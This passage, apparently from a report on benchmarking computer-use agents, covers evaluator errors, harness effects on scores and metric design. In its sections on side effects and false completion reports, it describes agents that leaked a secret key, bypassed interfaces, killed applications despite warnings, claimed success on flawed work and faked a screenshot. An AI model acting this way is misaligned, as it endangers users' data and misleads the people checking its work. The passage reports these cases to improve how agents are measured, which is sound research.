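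GRADE correctly judged 87.37% of 879 attempts that people had labelled in three rounds of review. It wrongly failed 25 attempts and wrongly passed 86, or 31% of the 274 it passed.

Errors like these also narrow the gap between agents' scores. With GRADE's error rates, an agent that truly succeeds on 10% of tasks would score about 20%, while one that succeeds on 60% would score about 58%, so a 50-point gap would shrink to 38. When GPT-4o replaced Gemini 3 Pro, the model GRADE normally uses, the number of false passes rose from 86 to 279.

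People aren't necessarily better judges. Sui and colleagues asked five people without special expertise to judge 100 ambiguous attempts. Each person's verdicts matched the reference labels 49–60% of the time without the written criteria and 56–67% with them. But the criteria also lowered their average agreement with one another from about 74% to 70%, so high agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right.

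### Intermediate goals and other routes

OSWorld-Pro, released in September 2026, scores progress within a task. Researchers at Nvidia divided its 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. People labelled each step of a set of attempts, and a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges new attempts. When judging whether a subgoal was complete, the model matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% achieved by an independent human reviewer. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist.

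Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. The OSWorld-Pro score is the share of tasks on which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, with no partial credit. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are also new and use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, so the gap between the scores can't show how much stricter process scoring is.

The subgoals are more useful for showing how agents fail.

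| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal done (%) | Feasible subgoals done (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 93.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 52.5 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol complete almost the same share of tasks, but Sol misses half as many subgoals. Sol tends to have nearly finished the tasks it fails, while Opus 5 tends to leave much more undone. A user who can fix small omissions might prefer Sol, even though Opus 5 scores slightly higher on completed tasks.

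A common objection to intermediate goals is that they penalise an agent for taking a valid route that nobody foresaw. OSWorld-Pro partly avoids this because many of its subgoals are results, such as adding a chart to a workbook, rather than particular clicks. It also leaves out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another, so agents less often have a choice of order. But each subgoal names an application, so an agent that made the same chart in another program might lose credit.

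*OSWORLD 2.0* handles this better by checking an average of about 27 properties of the final state, which the agent can bring about in any order. This gives partial credit without prescribing how the agent does the task. Final-state checks can't cover steps that leave no lasting trace, such as reading a warning before deleting a file, so checking those steps still requires a record of the attempt. A sensible rule would be to require a step only if the user asked for it or the result is impossible without it.

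Scoring by intermediate goals can also give too much credit. OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as complete if at least one step completes it. Under that rule, an agent that submitted a bank transfer twice would get the same credit as one that submitted it once, and an agent that made a correct edit and later undid it would still get credit for the edit. A benchmark that scores progress should therefore also check the final state and, like GRADE, list things the agent must not do.

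### Side effects and unsafe actions

An agent can do everything the user asked and still cause harm. *OSWORLD 2.0* adds checks for side effects to some tasks and reports safety separately from the main score. In one attempt, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, along with a file containing a secret access key. In another, the agent filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio to a computer with about 398 MB free.

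The GitLab upload shouldn't count as a success for the user, but recording it only as a failure would hide the difference between an agent that can't upload a project and one that uploads it carelessly. A benchmark could report how often the agent completed the task, how often it caused harm, and how often it completed the task without causing harm. The harm rate isn't enough by itself, because an agent that does nothing would score perfectly on it.

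Detecting harm is difficult because a task's makers can't foresee every mistake. A benchmark could compare the machine's entire state before and after the attempt and flag any change that the task didn't require. Ordinary programs constantly write logs and temporary files, so the comparison would need a list of changes to ignore. It would also miss a secret that the agent sent to another service unless the benchmark controlled that service.

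*OSWORLD 2.0* also reports how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved when they met obstacles. In 216 attempts, they extracted hidden application data in about 14% of cases and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. A benchmark should count broken test rules separately from damage to the user. Reading a page's data through the browser may break a screen-only rule without hurting anyone, but one agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, which could destroy a user's unsaved work.

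### False reports of completion

People rely on an agent's final message to decide whether to check its work. In Artificial Analysis's office study, models were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete, yet 349 of the 400 imperfect attempts ended with an unqualified report of success.

That is 87% of only the imperfect attempts, some of which may have lost just a few points. Many of the reports were probably sincere. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models Artificial Analysis examined, and a model that has misread a number may have no reason to doubt its result. Drawing a fake screenshot is different, because the record shows the agent making it. Both mislead the user, but rechecking the work is more likely to prevent a sincere mistake than a fake screenshot.

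A benchmark can measure how often an agent falsely reports success by comparing its final message with the evaluator's verdict. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and says "done" every time, so it makes 10 false reports. Another completes 80 but warns the user about 15 of its 20 failures, so it makes five. Someone who can redo the flagged tasks but has no time to check the others might reasonably prefer the second agent. The benchmark would also have to count unnecessary warnings, because otherwise an agent could avoid false reports by adding a warning to every message.

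The agent's final message shouldn't influence the verdict. Sun and colleagues treat it as a claim that can suggest where to look but can't prove that the agent met a requirement. If an agent says it saved a document, the evaluator should open the file.

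## How the software around the model changes the score

Even with a perfect evaluator, the same model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on the harness, which turns the model's replies into clicks and keystrokes. If the harness can't interpret a reply, nothing happens on the screen, even if the model identified the right button.

### What the harness determines

*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three interfaces through which a model can request an action, such as a click 780 pixels from the left edge and 126 pixels from the top of a 1920 × 1080 screen.

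| Interface | The same click | How it gives positions |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | `click(x=780, y=126)` | Two separate whole numbers, in pixels |
| Unified | `computer_use(action='left_click', coordinate=[406, 117])` | A pair of numbers from 0 to 999, whatever the screen's size |
| Code | `pyautogui.click(780, 126)` | Pixels, in a Python program that can hold several actions |

Mixing up the two number systems might not produce an error message. On this screen, 406 and 117 are also valid pixel positions, so a model that gave them to the primitive interface would click far to the left of the target.

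The harness also sets the number and resolution of the screenshots, how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context, and what happens after an invalid reply. It may add tools as well. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports results on OSWorld-Verified from a harness that adds a command line and a file editor to the mouse and keyboard. Another team could report a score on the same benchmark from a harness that has neither tool.

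Some models learn only one set of conventions in training. *Orchard* (2026) describes a coding model, Scale-SWE, that gave invalid output in every harness except the one its developers had trained it with. Its score in the others was effectively zero, although it could evidently write code. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and may not carry over when either changes.

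### One model, 126 harnesses

In their November 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues measured how much scores change when only the harness changes. They gave eight models the same 55 OSWorld tasks, three to six from each of ten kinds of software. They combined the three interfaces with three reply formats (the model's built-in tool-calling format, a block of Python or a block of JSON), seven combinations of history and screenshots, and two image resolutions. This gave 3 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 126 harnesses and about 55,000 attempts.

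Each attempt allowed 50 valid replies. If a reply was invalid, the harness sent the same request again with no explanation of the error. After three invalid replies in a row, the attempt ended with a score of zero.

In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues changed only the interface. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 87.66% with the primitive interface and 32.72% with the unified one. Qwen3.8 Flash Next, from Alibaba, rose from 28.90% with the primitive interface to 81.64% with the unified one. A benchmark's choice of interface would therefore determine which of these models leads, by at least 48 points either way.

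Qwen's attempts to insert an audio file into a presentation show how this happens. With the unified interface, it inserted and saved the file in 13 replies and scored 100. With the primitive interface, it tried to click at `x=[780], y=[126]`. The square brackets make each number a one-item list, but the harness accepts only plain numbers. Qwen made the same kind of mistake three times, which ended the attempt before the mouse had moved.

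Zhao and colleagues ran each task only once in each harness, so some of the differences are due to chance. When they ran one Qwen configuration three times, its average ranged from 70.47% to 83.02%. Chance could therefore explain a gap of a dozen points between two harnesses, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 50. The differences also went in the same direction when averaged over 18 matched pairs of harnesses. Kimi K3 scored 38.52 points higher with the primitive interface than with the unified one, and Qwen scored 34.48 points lower.

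The table shows each model's average score across all 126 harnesses, its scores with the worst and best harnesses, and its range of scores without the top and bottom tenth.

| Model | Average (%) | Worst (%) | Best (%) | Middle 80% of harnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.31 | 57.99 | 94.37 | 84.27–94.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.58 | 14.29 | 94.07 | 52.45–88.33 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 72.89 | 9.09 | 92.36 | 49.80–86.90 |
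| GLM 5.3 Flash | 67.99 | 10.91 | 90.71 | 38.91–86.70 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 62.87 | 24.35 | 88.91 | 39.43–79.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.27 | 3.77 | 95.87 | 33.02–90.54 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.62 | 1.82 | 81.62 | 3.64–70.54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.45 | 0.00 | 56.00 | 1.87–43.58 |

Astra and Fable 5 are nearly tied in their best harnesses but almost 13 points apart on average. Kimi K3 has the highest best score of the eight models but only the sixth-highest average. Its 95.87% is probably a little high, since the highest of 126 noisy results tends to owe something to luck. Still, six of the eight models have a best score within about seven points of it, so these tasks hardly separate the leading models when each has a well-chosen harness.

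The interface mattered most for six of the eight models, but how much the agent could remember also mattered. Replacing the full record of earlier turns with short summaries of the actions lowered every model's average, by 6.66 to 24.47 points (11.45 for Astra). Extra screenshots helped only up to a point. Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 76.85% with one, 84.92% with three and about 82.5% with ten, though the best number of screenshots varied from run to run.

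The settings also interact. Switching Qwen from built-in tool calls to Python blocks lowered its score by 2.10 points with the unified interface but raised it by 14.52 points with the primitive one. A developer who tunes one setting at a time could easily miss the best combination.

### The Harness Index

Zhao and colleagues propose a single number, the Harness Index, to summarise how well a model does across harnesses and how much its scores vary. For one task, with scores s_1 to s_H under H harnesses, it is

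HI = 100 − √( [ (100 − s_1)² + ... + (100 − s_H)² ] / H )

They compute this for every task and then average over the tasks. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones.

Suppose a model scores 100 on a task under one harness and 0 under another. The shortfalls are 0 and 100, their squares average 5,000, and the square root of 5,000 is about 70.7, so the index is 100 minus 70.7, or about 29. A model that scores 50 under both has two shortfalls of 50 and an index of 50. Both models average 50, but the index is higher for the one whose score doesn't depend on the harness.

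Most OSWorld tasks are either passed or failed, so a more typical contrast involves several tasks. One model might pass the same half of the tasks in every harness and fail the rest. Its index is 50, the average of 100 for each task it passes and 0 for each task it fails. Another might pass every task in half of the harnesses and none in the rest, which gives it an index of 29. Someone moving an agent into a new system would have good reason to prefer the first model, because its results in other harnesses predict its results there.

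However, the index can't tell sensitivity to the harness from ordinary luck. If a share p of the harnesses lead to a pass and the rest to a fail, the formula reduces to

HI = 100 × (1 − √(1 − p))

which depends only on p. An agent with an even chance of passing each attempt, whatever the harness, would also get about 29. Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation twice more for two models, and the index moved by at most 2.75 points. That shows the index is stable, but it would be just as stable for an agent whose results were pure chance. To isolate the effect of the harness, a study would have to compare the variation between harnesses with the variation between repeated runs in one harness.

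The index also adds little to the ranking in this study, because it puts all eight models in the same order as their plain averages. Astra has the highest index, 73.62, followed by Fable 5 with 57.28. The range in the table above is more informative because it shows how low scores can fall.

More importantly, averaging over 126 harnesses may be unfair. Each counts equally, including those in which Kimi K3 almost always fails, and no competent developer would deploy it in one of those. Some failures also come from strictness that serves little purpose. For example, a slightly more forgiving harness could have read `x=[780]` as 780.

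A company that builds its own product can choose the harness, so it cares about a model's score in a good harness. A company that has to fit a model into existing software may have no choice, so a wide spread in scores across harnesses is a risk. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the weights matter by giving each way of keeping history the same total weight. The index fell by 0.93 to 4.56 points, and the order of the models stayed the same. But this check reweights the same 126 harnesses, so it can't show whether they resemble the ones people use.

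*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem that any measure of variation across harnesses depends on which ones researchers sample, and that the field has no standard for choosing them. Researchers should publish the score for every harness they test, so that readers can average over the ones they might use.

### The same models in commercial software

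The 126 harnesses were built for an experiment, but we can also look for the effect in products that people use. Li and colleagues ran two models on WeaveBench, whose tasks need both the screen and the command line, in four programs for running agents: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes. They added the same screenshot tool and nine mouse and keyboard actions to each program and otherwise left it unchanged.

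| Tasks passed (%) | Codex CLI | OpenClaw | Hermes | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2 | 35.1 | 28.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 14.9 |

Each model did best in its own developer's program and worst in the rival's. Opus passed 47 of the 114 tasks in Claude Code but only 15 in Codex CLI. The models' ranking also changed, even between the two open-source programs, although those gaps were only two and four tasks.

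Li and colleagues conclude that the models' tool-use habits interact with each program's formats, prompts and way of running the agent. That seems likely, but the quality of the connection between model and program could also explain part of the drop. GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of the web development tasks in Codex CLI and none in Claude Code, which suggests that something broke rather than that the model became somewhat less capable. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison of coding programs in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

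### Are format errors trivial?

Much of this arguably has nothing to do with using a computer. Putting a number in square brackets is a mistake a programmer could fix in a minute, and if a study gives it a zero, the score may reflect how strict the study's scoring is.

Zhao and colleagues tested the easiest fix on Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which was to have the harness send each invalid reply back to the model with a message explaining the error. In 98.70% of these cases, the model produced a valid reply within the usual three tries. In the audio task, it first put both coordinates in the x field and left out y. After the error message, it clicked correctly and completed the task.

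The objection is probably right for Kimi K3, because most of its losses seem to come from formatting. Invalid replies ended 34.38% of its attempts, more than half of them at the first step, and all the attempts that ended this way scored zero. Its overall average was 58.27%, so its average over the remaining attempts was about 58.27 / 0.6562, or 89%, about the same as Astra's overall average. However, the remaining attempts may have been on somewhat easier tasks, and nobody has tested Kimi K3 with error messages.

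Formatting errors explain less of Qwen's drop with the primitive interface. Invalid replies ended 20 of its 55 attempts in the comparison described earlier. Even if Qwen would otherwise have completed all 20 tasks, invalid replies would account for only 36 of the 53 points it lost. Another 16 attempts used up all 50 replies, compared with two under the unified interface. Those 16 contained many valid actions but didn't complete the task.

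Correcting an error doesn't guarantee success either. Among attempts in which Qwen recovered from at least one invalid reply, 37.93% still scored zero, though Qwen would have failed some of those tasks in any harness. Recovery also takes extra replies. The audio task took 13 replies with the unified interface and 41 with the primitive interface and error messages, so the agent would have failed in the second setup if it had been limited to 30 replies.

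Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen with and without error messages in three harnesses, and the messages raised its scores by 1.46 to 4.40 points. All three harnesses used the unified interface, which suits Qwen, so the gain could be much larger where it makes more mistakes. Error messages fix most invalid replies and are easy to add, so a benchmark should include them to make the remaining score differences depend more on the agents.

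Training can also help. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, on about 300,000 recorded steps, a tenth of which came from all 126 harnesses. Its average score rose from 63.19% to 68.30%, and it improved in 95 of the harnesses. They credit the varied tenth of the data, but there is no comparison with a model trained only on the other nine tenths, so the gain could just as well come from extra practice at operating a desktop.

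### Why coding agents depend less on the harness

Researchers who study coding agents disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks of fixing faults in real software. Scores varied by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in different harnesses, but by only 2.5 to 5 points when different models ran in the same harness.

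However, the study's design almost guarantees that the harness will look more important than the model. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, but harnesses that ranged from a bare minimum to one that checks its own work and can return to an earlier state.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three popular, unmodified programs. As a control, which earlier studies had lacked, they reran the same model in the same program and counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or back. On 45 hard tasks, switching programs typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same program. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

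One program, OpenCode, was an exception. It trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model but led one of them by 14 points with another model. The effect on cost also depended on the model. With some models, the most expensive program cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness had little effect on success. Across its 642 coding tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, differences between three models explained 2.7%, and differences between three harnesses explained 0.3%.

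Kimi K3 was one of those three models, and its score hardly changed between harnesses. So the same model's score can be steady on coding tasks and vary by 55 points when the model uses a screen. One likely reason is that text commands look much the same everywhere, while every GUI harness has its own way of describing a position on the screen. Coding harnesses have also had many users to find their faults, while most of the 126 experimental harnesses have had none. But this difference in use can't be the whole explanation, because WeaveBench scores still varied greatly between Codex CLI and Claude Code, which are both mature programs.

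*Agents' Last Exam*, where about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, falls in between. According to Liu and Han, scores on it varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Most of those results are from single runs, so chance may account for some of the 4.9-point spread.

### A common harness or each developer's own

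A benchmark can run every model in one common harness, run each model in its developer's harness, or report both.

With a common harness, every model gets the same information and the same actions, so a high score can't come from better software around the model. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test on a simulated personal computer, gives six models the same computer and command-line tools. But a common harness can still favor some models. Whether Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 Flash Next scores higher depends on the interface. One small Qwen model's scores fell to zero on *MyPCBench* because it wrote malformed tool calls. It couldn't use that harness, but it might have been able to do the tasks with a different one.

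A shared harness can also remove something a model relies on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this complaint about a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but its customers get the same settings.

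ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that the harness can change a model's score by a large amount. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7%, its best result, at the maximum. In a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory, its best score was 99.9%, and reasoning effort mattered much less, since it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle games rather than office tasks, but a GUI agent on a long job also has to remember what it has worked out.

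Using each developer's own harness avoids these handicaps and comes closer to what customers experience. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for training and testing computer-use agents, takes this approach. It has one harness per model and supports 14 model families. But a reader can't tell whether a better score comes from a better model or a better harness. A developer could also tune its harness to the benchmark, and small developers may not have the staff to build a good one.

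Scores are also hard to compare when models share only part of their setup. In the main experiments of *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool while the others wrote Python code, and only some models could send several actions at once. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks when it could send several actions at once and 13.9% when it couldn't. GPT-5.5, which always sends several, completed 13.0%. Opus therefore leads by about five points or one, depending on this setting. Its partial score was about 49% either way, so the difference between its two completion rates may be partly luck.

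The developer's harness also needs limits, or it could change the task. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents work, connects each model's own agent or interface to one shared desktop interface and converts its coordinates to pixels. Codex keeps its usual command line, but can only reach files in a separate sandbox that way, and it is instructed to operate the test desktop only through the shared interface. In this way, a benchmark can standardize what passes between the agent and the desktop and leave everything on the agent's side to its developer.

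Reporting both results takes more work, but it shows both how models compare under equal conditions and how well each works as its developer intended. ARC Prize now labels and reports the two separately. The OSWorld site run by Xie and colleagues makes a related distinction, listing results that the team produced under uniform settings separately from those that developers report themselves.

A shared GUI benchmark should do both, and it can make the common harness fairer with little extra work. The harness should return error messages and accept several action formats. Evaluators could use a few practice tasks outside the test to choose each model's format. They have to choose before the test, because picking the best of several test results would reward luck.

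This adds to the earlier recommendation to run each task once through the screen alone and once with every channel open. Doing both in both harnesses would take four runs per task, but three are enough: the common harness with the screen only, the developer's harness with the screen only, and the developer's harness with every channel open. The first two runs differ only in the harness, so comparing them shows what the developer's harness adds. The last two differ only in the channels, so comparing them shows what the extra channels add.

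## Which numbers to report

A benchmark produces a result for every attempt, and its makers have to reduce these to a few numbers. Their choice of numbers can change which agent ranks first from the same results.

### Full and partial completion

If an agent meets 26 of a task's 27 requirements, its partial score is 96.3% and its full-completion score is zero. Neither number measures how useful the work is. The user loses almost nothing if the agent got a column width wrong, but a tax return that it filled in and never submitted is worth much less than 96.3% of a submitted one.

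A partial score can also include credit for doing nothing. If five of the 27 requirements are to leave something unchanged, such as the other sheets in a workbook, an idle agent scores 18.5%. Benchmark developers can check for this by running an agent that stops immediately and publishing its score.

Full completion hides progress, because an agent that meets three of a task's 27 requirements gets the same zero as one that meets 26. It can also make steady improvement look sudden, because small chances of error add up, as with the fifty renamed files. If an agent's chance of meeting each requirement rises from 95% to 99%, independently of the others, its completion rate on tasks with 27 requirements jumps from 25% to 76%. In practice, one misread email can make an agent fail several requirements at once, so the jump is usually smaller.

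Partial score and completion rate can rank agents in opposite orders, as they did with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld-Pro. In an extreme case, an agent that misses one requirement on every task has a partial score of 96.3% but completes no tasks. An agent that completes 60% of tasks and meets no requirements on the rest scores 60% on both measures.

Both measures also depend on how the benchmark treats runs spoiled by errors in its own software. If 100 attempts include 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 test machine crashes, the success rate is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 67% if they are excluded. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of invalid runs separately, so that readers can see which rule applies.

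### Steps, seconds, tokens and dollars

*cua-speedrun* ran 56 combinations of model, harness and settings on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, using identical virtual machines. The table shows averages per task for some of these combinations. The times run from when the agent received the request until it finished or reached a limit, so they exclude set-up and grading. The scores include partial credit. Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

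| Model and effort | Score (%) | Time (s) | Cost ($) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6 | 126.8 | 0.708 | 2,060 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6 | 127.1 | 0.108 | 1,564 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8 | 89.5 | 0.531 | 1,579 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6 | 443.7 | 0.503 | 10,435 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8 | 73.6 | 0.011 | 1,063 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 57.6 | 268.0 | 0.592 | 4,125 |
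| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 33.6 | 492.2 | 1.401 | 1,598 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash matches Astra's best score in the same time for less than a sixth of the price. Kimi K3 comes within two points of them but takes more than three times as long. A table with only success rates would show these three as nearly equal.

The number of tokens an agent generates can be a misleading guide to its speed and cost. Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated far fewer tokens at low effort than at medium, yet it took almost twice as long and cost more than twice as much. At low effort, the agent called the model 56 times per task instead of 33, often repeating actions that had already failed. Each call also includes a screenshot and the history as input, which the count of generated tokens excludes.

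Steps are no easier to compare, because some agents send several actions in one step, as on OSWorld 2.0. Astra at low effort averaged 5.9 steps but 19.1 actions per task on OSWorld. Limiting Astra at extra-high effort to one action per reply left its score at 91.6% but raised its time from 127 to 183 seconds. A benchmark that reports steps should therefore define what counts as a step.

The time an agent takes to finish a task depends partly on the test software. OSWorld's software waits two seconds after every action before it returns a screenshot. Astra took 89.5 seconds per task with this wait and 99.0 seconds with a version that returned screenshots within 28 milliseconds, because some screenshots arrived before a menu or dialog had opened and the agent had to look again.

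The cost of a run doesn't include the cost of redoing failed tasks. If a person paid $30 an hour spends five minutes redoing each one, every failure adds $2.50. Treating the scores as success rates, the expected cost per task is then about $0.97 with Luna, $0.76 with Astra at low effort and $0.32 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Luna would cost three times as much as Gemini overall, even though its runs cost a tenth as much.

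*cua-speedrun* marks the Pareto frontier rather than combining these measures. The frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. It is different for longer tasks. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort scored 35.3%, compared with 76.9% for Astra at extra-high effort. A buyer who chose the cheap Gemini setting because of its OSWorld result would probably be disappointed with it on longer tasks.

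### How many steps a task needs

We can also judge an agent's efficiency by comparing it with a person. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Two graduate students checked each other's sequences and performed them on the test machine. *OSWorld-Human* also groups actions that a user could carry out from a single screenshot, such as clicking a field, typing in it and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks needed an average of 13.2 actions but only 4.5 groups.

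Their Weighted Efficiency Score combines success with these minimum lengths:

WES = [ (1/n) × Σ r_t × (h_t / a_t) ] × (1 − f/S)

For each of the n tasks, r_t is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, h_t is the minimum number of steps, and a_t is the number of steps the agent took. The last factor lowers the score for effort wasted on failed attempts, where f is their average length and S is the step limit.

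The best of the 16 agents, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of tasks but had a WES of 15.6% against single actions and 9.6% against groups of actions. Abhyankar and colleagues divide the success rate by these two scores and conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But WES also includes a penalty for failed attempts, so these ratios overstate the number of extra steps. If the failed attempts used half the allowed steps on average, the successful ones would have taken only about 1.3 times the minimum number of single actions.

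The penalty can also rank a much worse agent above a better one. Suppose an agent does 99 of 100 tasks in the fewest possible steps, and its one failure runs to the step limit. Then f equals S, so the last factor and the agent's score are both zero. An agent that does 10 tasks perfectly and gives up after one step on the other 90 scores almost 10%. Reporting the step ratio for successful attempts and the length of failed attempts separately would be clearer.

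The study's timings are easier to interpret. Creating a restricted user account took Agent S2 over 40 minutes, and another agent, GTA1, took almost twice as long. The agents spent most of the time calling large models to plan and check the work. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to read a growing history.

The dollar figures are less clear. Abhyankar and colleagues give GTA1's average cost as $2.43 per task, but the model charges they list for 39 tasks add up to about $307, or nearly $8 per task. A benchmark should publish token counts and prices with its costs so that readers can check them.

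Agents have since become much faster on these tasks. Astra took 89.5 seconds on average, less than people's median of 111.94 seconds on the original OSWorld. The comparison is rough because Astra's figure is an average over 50 tasks and the human figure is a median over 369, but there is little reason to call the newest agents slow at short desktop tasks.

Professional work may be different. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on its tasks. One agent, OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, averaged 282 seconds on the tasks but completed almost none of them. When an agent fails nearly every task, its average time mainly measures how long it tries before stopping.

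### One number for success and speed

Wang and colleagues designed a measure for MMBench-GUI that needs no human reference, called the Efficiency–Quality-Aware metric (EQA). In its simpler form, it is

EQA = (1/N) × Σ (1 − t_i / t_max)

where N is the number of tasks, t_i is the number of steps the agent took on task i, and t_max is the step limit. The sum covers only the tasks that the agent completed.

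Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, each with a limit of 50 steps. It completes three of them in 10, 25 and 40 steps and fails the fourth. The completed tasks contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so EQA is 1.5/4, or 0.375. The success rate is 0.75.

The longer definition in the same paper gives different results. It adds up steps across tasks and measures the area under a curve of the successes so far. Taken literally, this makes the score depend on the order of the tasks. If the quickest of the four tasks comes first and the failed one last, the area is 0.60, but in reverse order it is about 0.34. In the supplement to their conference version, Wang and colleagues describe EQA as success measured over a range of step limits, which agrees with the simpler formula and doesn't depend on task order. A benchmark that adopts EQA should use that definition.

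EQA can change a ranking. On single-application tasks with a 50-step limit, GPT-4o with a separate grounding model completed 26.6% of tasks, and UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed 25.3%. But UI-TARS had the higher EQA score, 19.6% to 18.7%, because it needed fewer steps for the tasks it completed.

However, very different agents can get the same EQA. An agent that completes half of the tasks almost instantly and one that completes every task in half the allowed steps both score about 0.5. EQA also depends on the step limit. In the four-task example, increasing the limit from 50 steps to 100 would raise EQA from 0.375 to about 0.56, even if the agent did nothing differently. A graph of the success rate at each step limit contains the same information and avoids both problems.

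### Success on every attempt

Most published scores come from one attempt per task. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong. Two measures show how consistent an agent is: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed.

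If an agent has an 80% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then for k = 5

at least one success = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

five successes = 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

But an agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest would also average 80%. For that agent, both measures stay at 80% however many times it attempts each task. Distinguishing the two agents requires running each task more than once.

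*cua-speedrun* provides such runs for Astra, which attempted the same 50 OSWorld tasks five times at low effort. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. With the faster screenshots, it fully completed 40 tasks in all five runs, four in four runs, one in a single run and five in none.

| Full completion (%) | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
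| Independent attempts at 80% | 80.0 | 99.97 | 32.8 |
| The same 80% of tasks every time | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Astra, normal screenshots | 87.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Astra, faster screenshots | 86.8 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

Astra is far more consistent than it would be if its attempts were independent. With a success rate of 87.2% per attempt, it would then succeed five times in a row on only about half of the tasks. The faster screenshots hardly changed its average success rate but made it somewhat less consistent.

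The six tasks that Astra never completed are also worth checking, because some of them may be faulty. Astra scored 91.6% with partial credit in four of its five normal runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 got exactly the same score in some of their settings. Perhaps all three fail the same few tasks.

These results are for one model on short tasks with the same wording each time, and not every agent is this steady. In the harness study, a Qwen agent's average varied by more than 12 points across three identical runs.

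An agent that succeeds on every run can still vary in the steps and time it takes. Astra cleaned up a column of film titles correctly in all five runs, using between two and seven steps. Its two-step run filled the whole column with one formula and took 40 seconds, while the seven-step run took 97 seconds.

The right measure depends on the job. One good attempt is enough if an agent drafts five posters and a person picks one, but every attempt has to succeed if the agent pays a supplier each week. Pass@k is also useful only when somebody can recognise the successful attempt, and with bank transfers the failed attempts may already have done damage by then.

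### How the average can decide the winner

The top model on OS-Omni depends on which of its two overall scores is used. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 68.5% to 66.1% on the macro-average, which weights the seven columns in the results equally. Astra leads by 67.0% to 66.7% on the micro-average, which weights the 300 tasks equally.

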